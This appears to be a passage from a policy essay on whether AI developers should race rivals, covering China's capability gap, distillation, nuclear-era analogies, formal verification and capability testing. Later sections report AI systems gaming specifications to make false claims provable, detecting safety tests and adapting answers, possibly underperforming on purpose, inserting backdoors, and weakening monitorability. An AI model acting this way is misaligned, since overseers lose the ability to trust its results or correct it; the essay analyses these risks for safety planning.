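The benchmark gap can also mislead because it is measured between release dates, and developers hold models back. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced it in April but gave it only to selected partners, and the public first got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. Comparing public models during those three and a half months would have underestimated Anthropic's capabilities.

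The correction is simple in principle:

real gap = gap between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay

If Chinese models appear to be five months behind, but the leader holds its models back for three and a half months before release and the Chinese developer holds its own back for one, the real gap is seven and a half months. If the leader starts holding its models back for longer, the gap can also appear to close even though nobody has caught up. In July, scaling01 thought this was the most likely explanation for Kimi K3's apparent success, since OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have finished stronger models they had not released. Both companies have since released stronger models.

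Outsiders usually know neither delay. A Chinese company, or the Chinese state, could also have a model that nobody else has tested, in which case the estimated lead should be revised down. The leader knows its own delay and can estimate its lead better than the public can, but it can also stress how close the public models are if it wants permission to go faster, or hint at stronger unreleased models if it wants to reassure investors.

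### How much rivals copy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported large campaigns of distillation (training a model on a better model's answers), and Anthropic attributed some to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. The American companies have an obvious interest in making this accusation, but there is also evidence from China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and described increasingly sophisticated ways of using the output of American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation could undercut the chip controls, since a developer that learns from a better model needs less computing power to reach the same level.

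Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain the Chinese results. Chinese laboratories have also published innovations that American researchers recognise as real, including ways of running large models with less memory. The measurements are at most suggestive. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, which might mark the start of large-scale distillation. But scaling01, who noticed this, also lists other explanations, including that following is easier than leading and that Chinese developers train for the abilities this index rewards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does well in general but badly at the hardest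 hacking tasks.

The autumn of 2026 might have provided a better test of how much copying matters, but OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the new restrictions on overseas data centres came in. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late. The delay could be due to either change, so it isn't clear evidence that copying matters.

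The answer matters because, as Saunders points out about close competitors in general, a rival that copies cannot easily overtake. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and stops for a year, while the rival gains 2 points a month and draws level after five months. From then on, the rival has nothing better to copy and must rely on its own research. If none of its speed came from copying, the rival ends the year 14 points ahead. If half did, it ends 7 points ahead, and if nine-tenths did, only 1.4.

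The real advantage would probably be smaller at first, since copying should become less useful as the rival approaches the leader. But a rival that saw a chance to win might put more money into its own research. A leader that wants to slow down safely therefore has a reason to find out how much its rivals copy and to keep its best models out of their reach while it waits.

### Whether China is racing

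In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, finished in October 2026, Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and no sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American-linked actors have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence.

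Chan reaches a similar view from Chinese policy. He told Congress that Beijing aims to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science, education and government, rather than to achieve AGI. Its 2017 national AI plan and its recent "AI Plus" programme both promote the use of AI throughout the economy. The government gives special priority to robots and other AI in the physical world, a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan's testimony carries some weight because he gave it at a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where a more alarming account would have been welcome.

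Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models. A state that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would probably not allow this. But giving models away is a sensible way for a company in second place to win users, and the practice might end if a Chinese company took the lead.

The best evidence on the other side is the capacity China is building. Chan calls its drive for a self-sufficient chip industry "Manhattan Project-like", and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Independent chips are useful for factories and phones, but they would also remove the main obstacle to a race. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of building AGI, which is more ambitious than the government's plans. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. The Reuters documents suggest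 that the effort to copy American models is broad and that official bodies at least take an interest in it.

A secret programme would leave little trace in public plans, but so would the absence of a programme, so the lack of evidence is no reason to think one exists. A large programme would need huge numbers of chips, and intelligence agencies could look for signs that a state was amassing them. Other warning signs would be companies that suddenly stopped publishing research and models, or scientists who disappeared from conferences.

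Public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but is not racing to superintelligence. The evidence is fairly good on its policy but poor on its leaders' private intentions. A government can also change its mind faster than it can build a chip industry, so a careful opponent should watch both China's intentions and its chip industry.

The finding only partly weakens the build-first argument. Premise 1, that someone will build advanced AI soon whatever we do, requires capable rivals to keep going, whether or not they are racing. DeepSeek or Alibaba could reach AGI without any order from Beijing, and the state could then take control of it. The finding does undermine the more urgent claim that China has already decided to win at any cost, which supporters of racing use to dismiss negotiation.

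The United States has loosened some of its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the American claim that the two countries are racing.

### What rivals would do if the leader slowed down

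How rivals would react to a pause matters most to a developer deciding whether to pause, but it is the question with the least evidence. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 each lasted about two weeks, too short to show how its rivals would react to a year-long pause. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but their endorsement doesn't show that they would slow down themselves.

The clearest evidence about China shows how it responds to American pressure rather than American restraint. According to Chan, the US export controls of 2022 and 2023, which followed earlier ones under the first Trump administration, led Beijing to prioritize chip independence throughout the industry. The controls slowed Chinese AI, but they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. This suggests that Beijing responds strongly to what Washington does, so its course is less likely to be fixed. It doesn't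 show that Beijing would slow down if Washington did.

The gaps in computing power and the copying of American models give some indirect evidence of whether the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If China depends on both American chips and American models, the United States could slow its own companies and make it harder for Chinese ones to use the time to catch up. If China no longer needs either, an American pause would give it the lead after some months.

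A developer could learn more by offering to slow down on terms that rivals must accept or refuse in public. A refusal would be evidence that the rival intends to continue, which a developer that never asks can only suspect. Saunders adds that trying diplomacy requires little compared with racing.

Leaders will act on their beliefs about a rival even when these are wrong. The United States has twice built nuclear forces in response to a rival that turned out to be far behind. In the collection of papers by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than the long period of uncertainty before it, when states can easily misjudge one another. She therefore thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety. Both could accept that a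 false estimate of a rival is dangerous, but an accurate one does not always calm a race.

### The German atomic bomb

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that the uranium atom can split. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that this might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

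The fear was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and its army started a uranium project that autumn. In 1940 Germany captured a Norwegian factory that made heavy water, a material useful in some kinds of reactor. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the project. German physicists continued on a small scale, working mostly towards a reactor. That summer the US Army took charge of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, which eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

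The Allies overestimated the German bomb project because they inferred what Germany was doing from what it could do. They had few sources inside the project, and underestimating it seemed far worse than overestimating it, so they assumed the worst. By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger proof. He got it in November 1944, when a team of American investigators, code-named Alsos, followed the advancing armies into Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist, which showed that the work was still at an early stage.

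Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and did so on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. Historians often describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

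The other scientists carried on after Rotblat left. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested a bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan, which had never been the reason for starting the project. Rotblat later said that many of his colleagues had stayed to see whether their calculations were right, others because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He also remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

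The army and the laboratories gained most from the mistaken fear of Germany, which brought them money, materials and people they could hardly have got otherwise. By the time the investigators corrected the mistake, the project had new purposes and nearly had a bomb. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Saunders thinks the Allies might have learned the truth sooner, and says he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to build one.

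### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The United States planned to have far fewer by then, and politicians and journalists began talking about a "missile gap".

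The agencies had again estimated what a rival could build if it tried as hard as possible. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found few missiles, but they had covered too little of the country to establish how many there were. The flights gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt that there was a missile gap, but they were secret and he did not want to reveal them. People who knew less, or who stood to gain from a high estimate, dominated the public debate.

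Several parties gained from the mistaken American belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union. The US Air Force, whose estimates were among the highest, wanted more missiles and bombers, and arms companies wanted to build them. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against Eisenhower's party in the 1960 presidential election, which he won. The mistake also gave Khrushchev the prestige of a large missile force without the expense of building one.

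Better observation showed that the estimate was too high. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and later flights photographed most of the places where the Soviet Union could have based its missiles. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the White House quickly distanced itself from the remark. By September the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably about four. The United States had several times as many missiles, counting those on submarines.

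The debate about Chinese AI has some of the same features. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign dangers. Chinese companies also have an incentive to appear stronger than they are, somewhat as Khrushchev did. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 tests, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. None of the published results covered hacking, where government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models. Unlike missiles, a model's abilities can't be seen in satellite photographs, which show only the data centre it runs in.

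Kennedy's government kept building missiles after it learned that the Soviet Union had been bluffing about the size of its force, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which knew that the Americans had discovered the bluff, built a large force of its own, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

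## How to work out and test the capabilities required

A developer that wants to build advanced AI first could work out what its AI must be able to do to protect anyone, then test how far existing systems fall short. McNamara's analysts did something similar in the 1960s when they tried to work out how many nuclear warheads the United States needed to deter a Soviet attack. They calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy hardly any more. McNamara used the result to refuse air force requests for many more missiles.

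### From a purpose to a test

The work has seven steps:

1. State the outcome wanted, in terms an outsider could check.
2. List the tasks that would produce it.
3. Remove the tasks that people, existing models or narrow tools can already do.
4. Define each remaining task as an ability that somebody can test.
5. Estimate when a system will have those abilities, and how dangerous it will be by then.
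6. Add the time needed to do the work, and compare the total with the lead.
7. Write down in advance which results would change the plan.

The steps up to defining the abilities resemble capabilities-based planning, which defence ministries use to decide what forces they need. *Defense Governance and Management* (Taliaferro, Gonzalez et al., 2019) describes it as a way of preparing for a wide range of threats, rather than a few specific ones, while keeping budgets in line with policy. Planners decide what a force must be able to do before they choose equipment. For example, they might ask for the ability to move 5,000 soldiers across an ocean in a month, then compare ships with aircraft. Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share a general version of the process. It starts with government guidance, identifies gaps in capability, explores ways to fill them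 and ends with an investment plan the country can afford (Caudle, 2006, *Capabilities-based Planning*).

Canada's version looked for surpluses as well as gaps. According to the Canadian Forces' *Capabilities Based Planning*, planners compared their goals with the forces they had or would soon have, and could trace every gap and surplus back to stated government policy. An AI developer needs to look for surpluses even more than an army does, because finding one would show that the developer could stop building.

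The method has known weaknesses. The *Guide to Capability-Based Planning* warns that planners can find it difficult to work at such a high level of abstraction, and that people and equipment take different lengths of time to prepare. The second problem would be extreme for an AI developer, since a new model may take months to build and the institutions that must use it may take years to adapt. Defence planners also don't usually have to consider whether their equipment will act against its users, but for advanced AI, estimating how dangerous the system will be matters as much as estimating when it will be ready.

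Both estimates depend on judgement, and structured expert elicitation collects judgements with less bias than an ordinary meeting. In the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give estimates separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise. Other versions include questions with known answers, and give more weight to experts who were confident when right and unsure when wrong. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, suggests surveying experts and forecasters about how much a newly demonstrated ability changes the chance of harm. The Forum is an industry body whose members include most of the largest American AI developers, so those developers already know the technique. They could also ask experts when a system will be able to do a particular protective task, which is easier to estimate well than when AGI will arrive.

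Developers are most likely to neglect the step of subtracting what existing systems can already do. If today's models could provide half of the protection a developer wants, only the other half counts as a benefit of building the next model. A developer that counts all of it will accept more danger than the actual benefit justifies.

### Making widely used software hard to attack

Suppose a developer wants to be first so that it can secure the world's software before a rival's AI attacks. That goal is too vague to plan for. A better one would be that a careless rival's AI, once it can hack as well as the leader's does today, still can't take control of, say, the 500 programs that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on most. Outsiders could test this by choosing the programs and trying to break into them.

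Defenders can search a program for flaws and repair them, or they can prove that it has no flaws of a certain kind. If they search, the capability they need is relative to the attackers', because a better attacker may find a flaw they missed. If they use a proof, the requirement is much closer to absolute. When no input can make a program misuse its memory, even a more capable attacker can't find such an input. A developer that relies on proofs therefore has to stay ahead only until it has finished them and people have installed the proven programs.

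Formal verification means proving things about software, and until recently it was too slow for nearly everyone. In the best-known example, seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts years to verify even though it has only about 8,700 lines of code. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that in the process Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

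The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing can't rule out a crash, because nobody can try every input. Anthropic restated what the existing tests checked as mathematical claims, and Claude wrote the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, each of which exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed check, for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks.

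Nobody has to read the 180 million lines, because a small program called a proof checker goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, since it doesn't matter if they make things up. Proof checking is also valuable to a developer worried about misalignment, because an AI with hostile goals could refuse to write a proof but would find it extremely hard to pass off a false one. Writing proofs is therefore one of the few protective tasks for which an untrusted system might be useful.

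The safeguard has a gap because Claude also repaired some of the libraries before proving things about them. A hostile AI could add a backdoor that never makes the program crash, and the proof would still be valid. People would have to review the repairs, though these are far shorter than the proofs. Anthropic has published the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the claims that Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check them.

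### What remains to be done

An existing model therefore meets part of the requirement. The largest remaining gaps are that the proofs cover too few kinds of computer, too few kinds of flaw and too little code.

Claude's proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor family, and to a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with more complicated supporting code. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that a routine for comparing two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to analyse.

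The team, from two security companies, began in mid-September 2026, using frontier models guided by human experts. By the end of October, it had proved a security property of a complete x86 program from start to finish. The result assumes one particular processor, and the program may still crash while starting up. But the work took only about six weeks and used existing models. Moving from RISC-V to the computers people own seems to require a lot of engineering, but it isn't clear that this requires a more capable model.

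Security flaws that don't crash a program are harder to find. If a program shows one patient's records to another, for example, nothing visibly fails, so ordinary automated tools usually miss the mistake. Such mistakes are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Finding some logic bugs doesn't prove that none are left. That proof requires a specification, which is a written description of exactly what the program should and shouldn't do.

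Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. In one test they describe, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude's description passed every check, but it was very close to the appendix of a well-known academic paper and had little to do with etcd. In the same series of tests, descriptions by frontier models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

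A valid proof can be worthless if it proves the wrong statement. In one example, researchers gave an AI the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI translated the claim into formal language but quietly restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from a condition that never holds, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker removes the need to trust the AI that writes a proof. But an AI rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to make this kind of change, so developers have to trust it again if it also writes the specification.

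Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they would benefit if customers believed they still needed experts. But their evidence comes mostly from other people's tests, and it is consistent with how Anthropic worked. Anthropic avoided most of the difficulty by taking its claims from tests that human programmers had already written.

Large programs are another obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, with definite plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions. It recommends other defences for larger programs. Browsers and operating systems have many millions of lines. Even a perfect new version protects nobody until users install it, and the operators of critical infrastructure are slow to do so.

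The next step is to turn these gaps into tests, for which the table gives some possibilities.

| Remaining task | Ability required | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Cover ordinary computers | Prove the same properties on x86 and ARM | Give the AI the same 123 libraries and count the proofs it completes in a month |
| Specify what a program should do | Write specifications that rule out real flaws | Secretly add 100 flaws to several programs and count how many the specifications rule out |
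| Find logic bugs | Detect flaws that cause no crash | Use flaws that researchers have found but not yet published |
| Handle large programs | Divide a program into parts and prove how they fit together | Double the size of the program until the AI fails |
| Get the new versions installed | Mostly none, because this depends on people | Measure how long hospitals and power companies take |

The last row matters most for deciding whether to build a better model. Suppose the AI needs two months for the remaining proofs and specifications, and operators then need nine months to install the results, for a total of eleven months. If the rival's hacking ability is six months behind, which is within the range of recent estimates for Chinese models, the software stays exposed for five months. Doubling the AI's speed would save one month, while halving the installation time would save four and a half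 without requiring a developer to train a larger model.

The developer must also consider how dangerous its next system would be. Anthropic writes that AI can already find and exploit bugs easily, so the ability to attack software arrived before the ability to protect it was complete. A more capable general model would probably write better specifications, but it would also be better at hacking and at many things unrelated to software.

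The formula for the protective effect shows how little risk this one purpose could justify. Assume again that the rival's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If 30% of that risk comes from attacks on software and secure software would prevent half of those attacks, the protective effect is 0.15. Building first then lowers the overall risk only if our own system's risk is below 3.6%. If existing models could provide half of the protection anyway, the limit falls to 1.8%. A developer with several purposes could add up their effects, but would have to repeat the same steps for each.

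It should then write down what it would do with the results. For software, it might commit itself to three statements before testing anything:

- If our present model can complete the x86 proofs, we will stop giving software security as a reason to train a larger one.
- If our present model misses more than a fifth of the hidden flaws, we will first try to train a narrow model for writing specifications.
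- If installation takes longer than our lead, we will spend the money on installation.

A developer could still have other reasons to build the larger model. It would just have to say what they were.

### Turning tests of danger into tests of sufficiency

Developers already test their models extensively, but mostly for dangerous capabilities. They hardly ever test whether a model is capable enough for the purpose that supposedly justifies building it. The Frontier Model Forum defines its assessments as procedures for finding abilities that could increase risks to public safety, such as helping people make biological weapons. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards or slows down. This system has no threshold at which a developer can stop because its model is capable enough for that purpose.

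The Forum describes three main kinds of assessment, and each could help to answer the other question.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already examined. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology than an older one that was safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new model is safe enough too. Most of the tests run automatically and take a few days. To test for sufficiency, the developer would give both models the protective tasks. If the older model does nearly as well, the newer one adds little protection, however much more capable it is in general. The weakness is that scores on standard tests are often only loosely related to useful work. A model could gain ten points on a programming test without getting better at writing a specification for a hospital database.

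In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify the steps that prevent people from causing serious harm, and testers find out whether the model removes them. If amateurs who want to make a biological weapon usually fail in the laboratory, the testers measure how much the model helps them with laboratory work. This takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. Defenders have bottlenecks too, such as specifications and installation in the software example above. Experts can choose the wrong bottleneck, and testers usually examine one model at a time, although the Forum warns that an attacker might combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at details. A defender could do the same, so two existing models might already meet a requirement that neither meets alone.

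A bottleneck test for defenders also needs a stricter pass mark, because an AI that repairs nine flaws out of ten still leaves one for the attacker. Developers often compare a model with human experts to decide whether it is dangerous, but matching an expert on average might be far from enough if the work has to be right nearly every time.

A threat simulation assessment comes closest to real conditions. Testers might ask two groups of novices to carry out harmless imitations of the steps in a biological attack, give only one group access to the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. To test how well an AI helps defend software, a developer could recruit 200 organisations and give a random half the AI's help. After six months, professional hackers using the best available AI would attack all 200, with the owners' permission. If the hackers broke into 60 of the organisations without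 the AI's help and 20 of those with it, the AI would have reduced successful attacks by two-thirds.

Such an experiment would directly measure part of the protective effect, which otherwise has to be guessed. It would also account for the time it takes to persuade people to install things. But it would be expensive, and it would measure protection only against the attackers active at the time. The Forum also points out that a well-run simulation removes obstacles people face in reality, for example by giving would-be attackers a laboratory and a clear goal. A study of defenders might similarly attract organisations with unusually competent staff and so exaggerate what the AI could do elsewhere.

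### What the tests can miss

Tests can show that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, illustrate this with an early test of hacking in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

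Barnett and Thiergart, of MIRI, are concerned that developers will mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. A lower bound is more useful for testing whether a model is capable enough, because a model that passes can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test. But a failure can lead a developer to build a new model it doesn't need. A developer that needed to exploit those flaws, perhaps to show their owners how serious they were, might have looked at the 5% and decided to train a larger model when it needed only better tools. Before building a new system to fill a gap, a developer should therefore try as hard to get the required ability out of its present system as an attacker would try to get a dangerous one.

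Tests that underestimate a model's abilities make its developer more likely to keep building, because continuing looks safe if the tests miss a dangerous ability and necessary if they miss a protective one.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, offer a way to calculate the delay. They put a system's ability on a single scale and use *r* for the sensitivity of the tests, which is higher when more good tests cover each part of the scale. If *r* is constant and the system has gone a distance *d* past a threshold, the chance that the tests have revealed this is:

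chance of noticing = 1 − e^(−*rd*)

With *r* = 1, there is a 63% chance that tests will have revealed that a system has crossed the threshold by the time it is one level past it, and an 86% chance by two levels. With half as many tests (*r* = 0.5), the chances fall to 39% and 63%. On average the system goes 1/*r* levels too far before anyone notices, which is one level when *r* = 1 and two when *r* = 0.5. Bova and colleagues apply the model to dangerous capabilities, but the same arithmetic applies to testing whether a system is capable enough to protect against danger. A developer with few tests of protective ability will build well beyond what it needs before it finds out. They also identify competition between developers as a cause of poor testing, so the race that makes it urgent to know which capabilities are enough also makes developers less likely to find out reliably.

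Models increasingly notice when people are testing them, and OpenAI reports that its newer models often can. A model that recognises a test may give the answers its testers expect, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains. People may also find it harder to catch a model that does this. Monitors, often AI systems themselves, read an agent's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

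If a model behaves differently in tests than it does elsewhere, this distorts estimates of how dangerous it will be more than it distorts tests of a protective ability whose answers a machine can check. For example, a model can't produce a valid proof by guessing what the testers want. It could still deliberately do badly, and the developer might then conclude that a more powerful system was needed, which might serve a misaligned model's goals. Barnett and Thiergart note that further training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, but only if people have examples of the right answers to train on. They would have few examples for a task that no human can do.

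The most capable systems are also secret, so an outsider who lists the remaining tasks may include some that an unreleased model can already do. Developers could correct the list without releasing the model by publishing its results on the protective tasks. Results on writing proofs help an attacker much less than results on breaking into computers.

Testing can also do harm. A test closer to real conditions can teach the developer more, but it can also do more damage. After AI agents acted against real people during one of its hacking tests, UK AISI stopped the riskiest of them. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most testing could resume around the start of October, with monitoring during the tests and tighter limits on internet access. A trial that allows hackers with the best AI to attack 200 organisations would need at least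 as much care.

The last difficulty is that the developer usually sets the pass mark. Suppose it decides that its AI must secure 500 programs, and its present model does so. If the developer wants to keep building more advanced AI, it can say that the real requirement was 5,000 programs, that rivals have improved, or that biology was always the more important purpose, and any of these could be true. A developer that wants to reassure the public might instead count a program as secure when a proof covers only one small part of it.

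The Forum recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who build it and those who make the final decision. It also describes preregistration, in which assessors record their methods and scoring rules before they begin, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the result. But it adds that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because researchers often discover the faults in a new test only while running it. This is a fair concern in a young science, and a developer could address it by publishing the results under both the old and new rules, with the reason for the change. Readers could then see whether the changes always favoured more building.

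### Whether anyone can know the requirement in advance

A sceptic could accept all this and still think it pointless to list the required capabilities, because nobody can know beforehand what a new kind of intelligence will need to do. People often discover the best uses of a general technology after building it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that AI may develop abilities its testers never thought to look for, and that the abilities they expect as warning signs may not appear first. Yudkowsky's version of the argument requires an AI that can do things its builders couldn't work out for themselves, which are hard to list. A bad list might even do harm if people treated it as fact, as they did the precise-looking estimates behind the missile gap.

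The objection holds for some purposes, since nobody can write a useful test for whatever a superintelligence might invent to stop its rivals. But a developer can't rely on this objection and also claim to know that being first will make the world safer. If it has no idea what its system must do, it can't tell whether the system will be able to do it before a rival catches up, or whether an existing model already can, so its estimate of the protective effect could be anything from 0 to 1.

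Forecasts can be good enough to use when the purpose is more definite. In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream by making proofs much cheaper to write. Anthropic and Theorem published their result ten months later. One successful prediction is weak evidence, especially when chosen in hindsight, and most software remains unverified. Still, Kleppmann identified what was holding the work back and what sort of AI would remove the obstacle, which is all a developer has to do under this procedure.

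A rough estimate can also settle a decision when every plausible value leads to the same choice. Suppose experts disagree about whether an AI would need one month or eight to write the missing specifications. If installation takes twelve months and the developer's lead is six, the developer will be too late either way and doesn't have to resolve the disagreement. If installation takes only two months, the AI has four months to write the specifications, which is enough under one estimate but not the other. The developer would then know to test next how quickly an AI can write them, and could start with the model it already has.

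## Tying the decision to race to evidence

A developer can assess the capabilities it needs and then ignore the results. To prevent this, it can commit in advance to a rule that specifies a measurement, the result that triggers action, and the action. The rule also has to specify who judges the result and who may change the rule. For example, a developer might promise to stop training larger models once its AI can do most of its researchers' work, and to resume only when an outside evaluator finds that people can reliably catch the AI if it sabotages that work.

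The case for racing depends on how close and how careless the rivals are, so the rule must also respond to evidence about them, whether it favors racing or slowing down. If a developer learns that a careless rival is eight months behind, rather than two as it had thought, the developer has six more months for safety research. OpenAI's charter contained a clause like this, a promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have cited their rivals' conduct mainly as a reason to require less of themselves.

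### What company policies say about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on AI that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Tegmark.

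The clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to provide them. It makes much less sense for misalignment, because a second badly controlled system adds to the danger from the first. Suppose the rival's system carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and OpenAI's carries an independent 5% risk. The total risk is 24%. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and its own risk rises to 8%, the total rises to 26.4%. The condition about overall risk should therefore rule out almost any relaxation of safeguards against misalignment, but OpenAI decides whether an extra 2.4 points is "meaningful".

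Staying more protective than the rival is also a weak promise if the rival has almost no safeguards. If every developer adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lower the minimum safeguards across the industry.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide those safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred that the company respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance.

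Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, and risk reports with provision for external review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) says the new version makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. This claim has some merit. The METR reviews of one of these risk reports, described earlier, gave outsiders more information than a bare statement that a model had or had not crossed a threshold. A single trigger is also a crude way to make decisions when the tests behind it are unreliable.

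Critics worried more about whether Anthropic could be trusted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless. They ask why anyone else should accept binding commitments if Anthropic won't.

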